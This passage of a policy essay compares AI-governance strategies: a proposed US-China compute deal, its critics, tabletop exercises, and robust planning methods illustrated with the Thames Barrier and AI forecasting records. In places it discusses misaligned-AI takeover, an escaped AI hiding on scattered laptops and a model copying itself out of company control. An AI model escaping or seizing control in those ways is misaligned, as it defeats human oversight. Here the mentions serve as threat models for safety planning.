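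The length of the delay follows from other parts of the plan. *Introducing Plan A* explains that inspectors could probably find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. A secret project using the rest would need somewhat more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose in roughly that time. It also cannot rely on lasting much longer, because arms-control agreements tend to collapse and cheaper computing will eventually let small groups train dangerous models. Anyone who thinks inspectors would miss 10 per cent of the chips can see that the schedule would have to be shorter. A general demand to slow down includes no estimates that critics could check in this way.

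The scenario assumes that the American government adopts the plan. The rest is a prediction of what would happen next, in which the other actors are meant to follow their own interests. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. Together, these estimates imply only about a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. The authors therefore also needed to consider what people should do if there is no deal.

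### If the deal does not happen

*AI 2040* sketches four alternatives. In Plan D, the default, companies race as fast as they can. In Plan C, the United States imposes safeguards but slows down by only a few months to stay ahead of China. Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, possibly through sabotage. Plan S shuts down advanced AI development. The letters B, C and D match those in an earlier scheme by Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, but conflict with China is now central to Plan B. In the short scenarios for these three plans, negotiations fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance.

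One supplement, an alignment roadmap for Plan C, advises a responsible company whose rivals are one to twelve months behind. The company would keep improving its AI until it was capable enough to take over safety research, then stop and spend most of its lead making the AI trustworthy before handing the work over. The roadmap describes itself as rough research notes and acknowledges that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result.

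Much of the roadmap is about when to depart from this default. A company with an unusually long lead should stop earlier. If China's progress depends mostly on stolen American models, a company that slows down early gives up little of its lead, because China slows down too. If the company cannot make the handover safe, it might stop and let rivals overtake it, then offer them its safety research, although the roadmap expresses doubt that any chief executive would agree. At every stage the company should also use its AI to gain time, for instance by developing verification technology, which would make a later move to Plan A easier. The roadmap is therefore less a timetable than a set of conditionals, which is the form Convergence Analysis expected a robust theory of victory to take.

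MIRI's draft international agreement is a second plan this detailed, and it resembles Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips to verify the limits, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Like Plan A, the agreement assumes that the two powers distrust each other, but Plan A would publish much of the research that MIRI would stop. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

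Kokotajlo's preference for Plan A depends partly on how long a deal can last. If development stops completely, a secret project may eventually overtake everyone, whereas under Plan A the public projects can adjust their speed to stay ahead. He also wants the economic benefits of human-level AI. But he told 80,000 Hours that if there were evidence agreements could hold for decades, it would be a strong argument for something much closer to Plan S. The two camps can therefore investigate how long agreements could hold, a factual question that would have been hard to find if each had only called for caution.

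### What critics found

The most detailed criticism concerns the computing power that accumulates during the delay. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to a city stopping a fire at its gates and then filling its streets with dry wood. Under the plan, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day.

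How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. If the risk is 10 per cent and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion anyway, the plan could cause the disaster it is meant to avoid.

The plan's answer to this problem is mutual destruction. Kokotajlo argues that if the new data centres are destroyed, the world will be no worse off than without a deal, and will understand AI better. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation, but here the same fear would stop a country from destroying a cheat's data centres. The country would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace them, which by then would make up most of the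 physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would give an enormous decision to the kind of technology the deal is meant to restrain.

Davidson also proposes taking the steps in a different order, using the argument from option value. Governments could freeze the supply of chips first, let AI improve slowly through better software, and build more data centres later if this proved dangerous. If they built the data centres first and then found they could not verify the deal, they would have to persuade people to demolish hugely valuable property. He concedes that better software is easier to steal and that adding computing power is probably the safer way to improve AI, so he only leans towards the change. He could raise this objection only because the plan put its steps in a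 specific order.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is about how governments would settle disputes. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other before eventually agreeing to a ban. The critic points out that countries usually sign agreements to get a better process than this, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures. Few leaders would leave their economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing what steps would come before either side used its power to destroy.

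One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought openness with hard bargaining was better than the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself put governments off signing. That seems right, and it shows a limit of writing a plan as a story. The AI Futures Project had written the scene and found it acceptable. A story can get past a missing procedure by having the characters reach a sensible agreement, but in a treaty draft the missing article on disputes would be obvious.

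The same critic doubted that China would feel weak enough to want a deal and feared that governments would use the monitoring equipment for surveillance. The author agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but thought the United States would then have more reason to. The author also argued that Plans B, C and D would be worse for surveillance and that Plan A would still work with much stronger privacy rules. A reader of the launch post raised a political objection like the one Hobbhahn had met. The reader objected that the plan seems to assume politicians will see AI as the safety community does by 2028, and that it does not consider that a government might take over the AI companies.

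Kokotajlo now wishes the story had the United States regulate its own companies before approaching China, which would make the offer more convincing and bring some of the benefits at once. Regulating first would also reduce a risk in the schedule. His median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but the deal in the scenario begins in 2029, so on his own forecast there is about an even chance that the deal would come too late.

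### Playing the plan through

The AI Futures Project has also run about a hundred tabletop exercises to test its ideas, with people playing governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research and cover roughly a year in six or seven turns. Players usually race one another and hand more and more control to the AIs. Those playing national leaders often reverse course after an alarming incident, but generally too late.

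About ten games began with the United States and China already willing to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, though, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. Alignment made little progress for several years, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These two games bear on a dispute among the authors about how much transparency the plan needs. Some had thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, but Kokotajlo insisted on full transparency, though he thinks it is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

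Three or four games ended in a situation nobody had designed. An international group controlled most of the world's computing power, one or both great powers had a small secret project, and an escaped AI was hiding on scattered laptops. The exercises are good at finding such combinations. But how often a combination occurs in the games is weak evidence of its real odds, because the organisers choose the starting point and the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. Games under Plan A went better, but they began with the two governments already in agreement, which skips the hardest step.

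### What detail costs

The AI Futures Project concedes that scenarios have drawbacks. A story must follow one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Readers therefore can't easily tell which events the project considers likely or which ones the plan depends on. For example, in the scenario the American government pays foreigners a smaller dividend from AI's profits than it pays its own citizens. Kokotajlo had to explain that this was a prediction about politics, and that he would prefer equal payments in the long run.

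Doubts about one part of a detailed plan can also spread to the rest. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) found the economics weak even if one accepts the technical argument, and so began to doubt the policy recommendations too. Readers can also miss the details entirely, because a full scenario is long and busy people rely on summaries. Axios' *First look* (2026) reduced the proposal to slowing everything down, although the scenario's economy nearly doubles in a single year.

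Writing a plan out in full can also make its writers too confident. They may pass over something they don't understand and feel surer of their views because the rest of the plan is so concrete. The AI Futures Project attributes part of this danger to the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to imagine. Adding detail can make a story easier to imagine, but it also makes the story less probable. For example, a war over Taiwan that ends the deal is easier to picture than the deal ending for some unspecified reason, but it is less likely because war is only one of the ways the deal could end.

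For the same reason, objecting that a scenario contains unlikely events is weak criticism. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out that a future without unlikely events would be even less likely. A contradiction is a good reason to revise a plan, but a consistent story may still have almost no chance of coming true. The authors' figure of 5 to 20 per cent had to come from their judgement of politics rather than from the story.

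The AI Futures Project thinks perhaps the biggest risk is anchoring, or becoming too attached to one version of the future. It therefore wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and favour policies that would work in several of them. Kokotajlo already wants the American government to adopt some policies of this kind in the next year or so, namely tracking AI chips, protecting whistleblowers and recruiting people who understand AI. Plans B and C would need these too, since both require a government that can regulate its own companies.

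## Testing options against many possible futures

For decades, planners in oil companies, defence research and water management have compared options across several possible futures, and they have developed step-by-step methods for doing so.

The oldest is scenario planning, which Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Shell made famous in the 1970s. A group lists the forces that could shape its future and picks the few that matter most and are hardest to predict. It combines these into a handful of stories and considers how each of its options would fare in each story. The funder might consider whether advanced AI arrives early or late and whether governments act on it, which together give four stories. Scenario planning tests the same options in several futures, while scenario scrutiny follows one proposal along one path.

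The group usually doesn't assign probabilities to the stories. This helps people think seriously about a future they dislike, because nobody has to concede that it is likely. But a handful of stories covers few of the possible futures, and may leave out the combination of events that would ruin a plan.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research institute RAND worked around this limit by using computers. In robust decision making, the people with a stake in a decision first agree on their goals, their options, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them. A computer then tests every option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. A search program looks for the conditions that best separate the futures where an option meets its goals from those where it fails. The group uses those conditions to improve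 the option, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it, and then repeats the test.

In conventional analysis, people first agree on the odds and then calculate the best choice. They can't get past the first step if some put the chance of an AI treaty at 10 per cent and others at 60 per cent. Under Lempert's method, they can start with the treaty campaign itself, agree that it fails if inspectors can't find hidden chips, and discuss what to do about that.

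An early study by Lempert's group compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technologies become cheaper and how news of them spreads among producers. The researchers picked out 1,611 varied futures in which the model reproduced fifty years of past economic growth and energy use. Emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures. The combination of tax and subsidies was robust under two scoring rules.

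A similar study of AI strategy would have less evidence behind it. The climate researchers could discard any future that contradicted the energy record, but there is no record of AI treaties to test a model against. The computer would still find combinations of assumptions that make a plan fail, but the results would give little indication of how plausible those combinations are.

Part of the method can be done without a computer. In assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army after the Cold War, planners start from a written plan and look for its load-bearing assumptions, the ones the plan depends on to succeed. The treaty campaign, for example, depends on inspectors being able to detect violations. The funder could pay for verification technology to make detection more likely, and could have a licensing law drafted in case inspectors can't detect violations. Trial inspections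 would give early warning of that problem.

### Adaptive pathways

Robust decision making often produces a strategy that changes over time, so planners must then decide the order of its steps. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier methods into a procedure for deciding that order.

Planners first set measurable targets. They compare these with what would happen in a range of scenarios if they did nothing new, and list actions that could close the gap. For each action, they identify a tipping point, the condition under which it stops meeting the targets, and estimate a sell-by date, when that condition will be reached. A dyke built for half a metre of sea-level rise has the same tipping point in every scenario, but its sell-by date is later if the sea rises slowly.

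When one action stops working, another has to replace it, so the planners join actions into sequences and draw them like a subway map, with stations where the policy can switch lines. In one illustration, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Of the four possible replacements, two would work for the rest of the century, one would last only about five years, and one would work in all but one scenario. The planners choose two to four preferred pathways, then decide what to monitor and set a trigger for each prepared response. The final plan states what to do now, including anything needed to keep later options available.

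Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on a simplified version of the lower Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Their scenarios had 35 to 85 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 and a Dutch population of either 12 or 24 million. The current plan looked adequate for about thirty years, and improvements might add ten more. The IJsselmeer, a large lake, supplies much of the country with fresh water in droughts, and the Dutch could store more water there by letting its level rise with the sea. The exercise also showed that using large pumps to hold the level down would rule out the supply options that depend on a higher lake.

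An adaptive pathway is a detailed plan because it fixes the triggers and next moves in advance, whereas adaptive capacity leaves those moves open. A pathway usually takes more writing than an ordinary plan because it also includes moves for futures that don't happen.

The funder's pathway might begin with verification research and ten experts. If Washington and Beijing open formal talks on limiting computing power, the funder expands to the full treaty campaign within three months. If no talks have opened by the end of 2028, the experts move to licensing law and a small verification team stays together in case talks start later. The funder must assign someone to watch for the talks and keep enough money unspent to pay for either branch.

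### The Thames Estuary plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan of this type for London in 2012, covering the period to 2100. Much of it concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close against high tides. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that every five years staff check indicators such as sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of homes, and every ten years they update the whole plan.

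The 2021 review found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building another at Long Reach. The agency kept all the options open after an economic review found that the alternatives were now much closer in cost and benefit. Whichever option it chooses has to be working by 2070.

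That date came into doubt in August 2026. Officials had told ministers that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close more often than expected, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Greenwich Wire (2026). A new barrier could take up to thirty years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. Earlier public estimates were £6 billion to £9 billion, Rosanes notes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*.

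If the agency decides in 2040 and the work takes thirty years, the barrier will be ready in 2070, just in time under the plan. If London needs one by 2060, the agency has to decide by 2030. If London needs one by 2050, the agency should have decided in 2020, before the 2021 review came out. A trigger has to come early enough for the response to be finished before the tipping point, so even a good monitoring system can give its warning too late. The agency gained from keeping its options open, since the two early favourites lost most of their advantage, but each year it waited left less time to build.

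The number of barrier closures had given an early warning. In the winter of 2013–14 the agency closed the barrier fifty times, breaking its own yearly limit for the first time, Carbon Brief reported. London's mayor called for a review of the city's flood plans. But a single very wet winter might have been chance, and committing billions of pounds after every bad year would waste a great deal of money. The Financial Times now reports that closures will reach fifty a year by 2035. Setting a trigger to ignore chance variation also delays the response to a real trend.

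The agency also can't carry out the whole plan alone. It owns just 12 per cent of the estuary's flood defences, according to the chair of the plan's advisory group in an Environment Agency press release, so landowners and local authorities have to do much of the work. Rosanes reports that some people inside the agency doubt enough landowners will cooperate to make the upstream upgrades feasible.

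The reviews did lead to changes, which is more than many long-term plans achieve, but they can't show that London is better off than it would have been under an ordinary plan with a fixed schedule. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier RAND argument that following one plan over time proves little about a planning method unless a competing plan runs in parallel. London can't run two plans for the Thames at once.

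### How the scoring rule picks the winner

An invented example shows how much the choice of option depends on the way planners compare results. A funder considers three futures. In the first, advanced AI arrives soon and governments do nothing. In the second, it arrives soon and governments act. In the third, it takes much longer. For each future, the funder scores a treaty plan, a technical plan led by AI companies, and adaptive capacity out of ten.

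| Option | Soon, governments inactive | Soon, governments act | Much later | Mean score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty plan | 1 | 10 | 7 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Company-led technical plan | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Adaptive capacity | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5.7 | 4 |

If the funder treats the three futures as equally likely, the treaty plan has the highest mean score, 6.0. Under minimax regret, the funder would instead choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which is capacity. An option's regret in a given future is the best score any option gets there minus its own score. The best scores are 7, 10 and 8, so the regrets are 6, 0 and 1 for the treaty plan, 0, 5 and 5 for the company plan, and 4, 4 and 0 for capacity.

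The two analyses use the same table, so a treaty advocate and a capacity advocate could accept every number in it and still disagree. The treaty advocate will risk a score of 1 for the chance of a 10, while the capacity advocate wants to stay close to the best available score in every future. A funder who compares only the options' worst scores would find capacity and the company plan tied at 3. If any score below 7 means catastrophe, the treaty plan succeeds in two futures and each of the others in only one.

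Equal weights are also a claim about the odds, although they look neutral. Suppose the analyst splits the first future in two, so that governments haven't noticed the danger in one and have noticed but are deadlocked in the other. Each plan scores the same in both as it did in the original. With four equally weighted futures, the treaty plan's mean falls to 4.75 and capacity's to 5.0, and the company plan wins with 5.5. The means change only because the split raises the first future's combined weight from one third to one half.

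Minimax regret is immune to that trick, but an advocate can steer its result by adding or removing options, without changing any score. If somebody removes the company plan from the table, the best score in the first future falls from 7 to 3. The treaty plan's greatest regret then drops to 2 while capacity's stays at 4, so the treaty plan wins, even though neither rule had chosen the company plan.

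If the first and third futures are equally likely, the treaty plan has a higher expected score than capacity when the chance of the second future is above about 27 per cent.

Another objection is that a robust option can be mediocre. Capacity is the best option in only one of the three futures. If AI arrives soon and governments do nothing, capacity scores 3 and the company plan scores 7. If every organisation chose by minimax regret, the field might have nobody good enough at any particular thing.

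But the funder can also get robustness by combining specialised plans, so a field can prepare for many futures without consisting of generalists. If half the money achieves half the result, dividing the budget equally between the treaty and the company plan scores 4, 7.5 and 5. The greatest regret is 3, which is better than capacity's 4, because the two plans fail in different futures. This protection comes with a lower mean score, only 5.5, and it would disappear if the treaty campaigners and the companies worked against each other.

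### How far this has gone for AI

Several governments and research groups have written scenarios for AI, but few have used them to compare strategies. The UK Government Office for Science published five for 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints to AI that is highly capable and hard to predict. They are meant to help officials test policies, but they only describe futures. In the OECD's scenarios for the same year, progress stalls, slows, continues or speeds up. According to Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the OECD gives them no probabilities and holds that the evidence can't rule any of them out.

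The Centre for Future Generations tested its policy options for Europe against five scenarios, though the test relies on its researchers' judgement. Modest options also pass this kind of test more easily. Hiring more AI specialists in government is rarely harmful, but a treaty may be most valuable in one scenario and of little value in another, so a test that requires good results in every scenario will tend to exclude it. The AI Futures Project also tests strategies in tabletop games, but most of the games start from much the same situation.

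Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making for AI but does not apply it to rival strategies. Mengesha mainly criticizes AI companies' safety policies for concentrating on preventing disasters and neglecting what everyone would do if prevention failed. The companies' capability thresholds act as triggers, but they are internal to each company and deal with one type of hazard at a time. A model that copied itself out of a company's control but could not improve itself might not set off any of them.

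Mengesha proposes a public registry to fill this gap. An independent panel would choose crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in every scenario, what would prompt them to act and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then find where two plans clash or where everyone expects somebody else to respond. The registry would be useful even to people who disagree about how likely the scenarios are, since they can still tell one another how they would react.

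Xavier's framework is for public bodies and has to remain usable whether progress slows, holds steady or accelerates. Certain capabilities or patterns of misuse would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Officials would review the arrangements every three or six months, compared with every five years for the Thames plan. Xavier says the framework has not been tested empirically.

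Existing AI rules mostly allow for revision without specifying what should cause it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four prominent frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and the US standards agency's risk framework. All four have review dates, but none has triggers in the sense of Haasnoot's method, because none specifies the information that would lead to a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before it added a use of AI to its high-risk list.

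Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a fault, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency will miss some. A regulator with an open-ended power can respond to a danger that nobody listed, but it can also put off responding indefinitely, and delay does more damage if harm spreads quickly. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which border closures are most useful early on, when the evidence for them is weakest. A response that requires firm evidence may therefore come too late to work.

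People who would have to obey a trigger often have reasons not to set one. Mengesha points out that a vague policy leaves a company more room to bargain with regulators and react to competitors, while a precise one exposes its priorities and limits its managers. False alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to loosen it. Monitoring costs money every year, and without steady funding it is reduced to occasional checks that give no useful warning.

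Uncertainty about where the danger lies makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players must contribute jointly to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. As part of the proposed remedy, companies would post bonds and lose them if a declared trigger was met and they failed to act. This would discourage companies from ignoring a trigger they know has been met, but it wouldn't correct a trigger set in the wrong place, and it would give companies a reason to choose triggers they will seldom meet.

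## How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the answer

Much of AI safety organisations' strategy depends on when advanced AI will arrive, but they have no indicator of that date comparable to the Environment Agency's measurements of how fast the sea is rising in the Thames. The funder's fifty policy experts will have had time to become senior officials if advanced AI arrives in 2045, but will barely have finished their training if it arrives in 2028.

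In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out how the arrival date should affect the order in which people do things. He argued that, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes, because people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that another risk was greater, that they had studied the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. If they had waited, they could have chosen better what to work on.

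Some work is still worth doing early. Course setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction, prevents more wasted work the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation more efficient, brings benefits in all the years that remain. Growth compounds, because new recruits can recruit others. Ord also mentioned serial depth, meaning that some research may have stages that nobody can do in parallel, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. He was least certain of this reason, since the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

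General-purpose resources such as money, political influence and committed supporters lose the least value when people can't foresee what will be needed, because their holders can apply them to whatever the final steps turn out to be. Ord therefore recommended focusing on course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade and postponing most research on specific risks. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real or make the subject academically respectable.

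Ord's 2014 case for building capacity depended on when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Ord guessed that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. That is about what 20 per cent annual growth would achieve from 2014 to 2040, when a movement would multiply 114 times. At the same rate, it would multiply nine times in twelve years and only 1.7 times in three. Ord expected growth to level off well before the end, and warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of judging far in advance which work will help, also fades as AI gets closer. The same argument therefore favours direct work once AI is only a few years away.

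When readers returned to Ord's argument in 2026, they discussed whether the effective altruism movement had used the intervening years well. One thought it should have invested more in growth, because despite its success it still lacked the talent and influence that big problems demand, and it had repeatedly drawn people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. Another thought that people who expect AI very soon had too much influence on the discussion. Nobody can know how those twelve years would have gone under a different strategy, but at the end of them much less time remained before advanced AI than a forecast of 2040 implied.

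### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returned to the question in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 1 in 10 chance that it arrives sooner and a 1 in 10 chance that it arrives later.

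Ord thinks everyone's estimate should be about this broad, because well-informed people disagree so much. Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting advanced AI soon, but by Ord's reading, his forecast at the time gave it a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two thirds of cases.

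Ord worries that ministers who hear that experts cannot name a year will choose whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who learns there is a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as before. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't agree until the events have begun. In the earlier worked example, the funder's experts were the better choice only if they had more than a two-thirds chance of learning in time which world they were in. If they need to learn the date itself, Ord's view implies that they will rarely do so in time.

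He recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into planning for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments hedge far too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on an early date.

If advanced AI comes late, it will arrive in a different world. By 2035 the United States will be two presidential terms further on, other companies may lead the industry, and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own. High unemployment could make voters far more willing to restrict AI. A treaty drafted around today's leaders and chips would fit that world poorly, while some proposals that seem hopeless now might pass easily.

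A late arrival also leaves time for projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or rising through a government department. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AI was too close, but he now counts it among the best things he has done.

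Ord guesses that a person's best option, if it takes five to ten years to pay off, will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI's arrival. His reason is that the best option is often several times better than the second best. In an interview in July, he said even a 50 per cent loss of expected value could be acceptable for a project with ten or a hundred times the impact. He also said individuals need not hedge against every possible arrival date themselves, as long as somebody is working on each.

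### The case for concentrating on the next few years

One reader of Ord's essay agreed with most of it but thought most people should focus on an early arrival. This reader put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. The reader also argued that work aimed at the near future achieves more per hour, because fewer people are doing it, the world will have changed less by the time it matters, and the danger is greater if AI comes early. The reader expected work designed for an early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, and thought work designed for a late arrival would less often be useful if AI came early.

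Let e be the chance that AI arrives before Ord's book can have any effect, and let k be how many times as much a given piece of work achieves if AI arrives early as it does if AI arrives late. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 in the late world, while the book is worth B there and nothing in the early one. The quick project then has an expected value of ke + (1 − e), and the book has B(1 − e), so the book is the better choice if B > 1 + ke/(1 − e).

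At Ord's figure of a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives within five years, the book has to be worth only 1.25 times as much as the quick project if early arrival gets no extra weight. That rises to 1.75 times if work counts three times as much when AI arrives early. With even odds of arrival within five years, the two thresholds are 2 and 4. If people's best options are often several times better than the alternatives, as Ord claims, some slow projects would still be justified, but far fewer.

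The formula assumes that the quick project keeps all its value if AI comes late. If a monitoring tool built for the models of 2026 keeps only 30 per cent of its value in that case, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.3. With Ord's odds and the triple weight on early arrival, the book then has to be worth only 1.05 times the tool's full value. Ord has good reason to expect such losses, since the large language models that now dominate AI did not exist nine years ago. The two sides could therefore agree on when advanced AI will arrive and still fund different work, because they disagree about how long today's work will stay useful.

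Another reader objected that people already do too little about an early arrival. In this reader's view, too many researchers study problems other than alignment without explaining how anyone would solve them in time, and too few people try to delay AI. Delay would also protect the value of other projects, which neither the book nor the monitoring tool would do. If a treaty reduced the chance of AI arriving within five years from 50 to 20 per cent, every five-year project would keep 80 per cent of its value instead of 50. The treaty campaign would then compete less with the fifty experts, because it could give the experts the time they need.

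### How the forecasts have done

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts it, found that a reader would have done well to expect whatever these leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

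| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important problems solved by October |
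| Most forecasters | Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32 per cent | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23 per cent | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| AI 2027 | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

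Todd's two test-score forecasts were higher than most other forecasters' but still far too low. Todd had also given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

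In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027, its scenario from April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace when averaged by category, or 75 per cent when averaged individually. In the scenario, the best AI scored 85 per cent on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 per cent. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

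Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent by August. A scenario that many people had dismissed as extreme was therefore one of the more accurate forecasts, though still a little too fast overall.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR stressed that it was unsure how to interpret the evidence it had found most informative, most of which Anthropic redacted from the report.

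Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace all of a company's human researchers, and they see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

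Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI may have to speed up researchers' own work about tenfold to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. If the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that some forecasters have shortened their timelines, while many people remain sceptical. Ord published his median forecast of 2038 before METR's assessment came out.

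### Late capacity and fixed dates

This record partly justifies moving every forecast date earlier, but eighteen months of errors in one direction are not many independent pieces of evidence. Todd attributes many of these errors to a single doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts improved once that doubt had gone. A planner who moves a forecast made in late 2026 earlier may therefore be correcting for the same mistake twice. The correction also applies better to what AI can do than to how society reacts, since forecasts about the economy held up.

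Even so, building capacity that matures late is riskier than it looked a year ago. Suppose the fifty experts need one year of training and four more to reach posts where they have influence. With Ord's odds, the programme keeps 80 per cent of its value, and with even odds it keeps half. If the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is right, AI may be able to do the experts' jobs soon after they finish training.

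These figures assume that the experts achieve nothing until the fifth year, but the funder can shorten that delay. It could recruit experienced officials who already hold useful posts and teach them about AI in a few weeks. It could also place trainees in government after three months and continue their training there. Money can in principle be used at once, but the shortage of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving means that spending it also takes time. If advanced AI arrives early, a programme that produces something useful every year loses much less than one that produces results only at the end.

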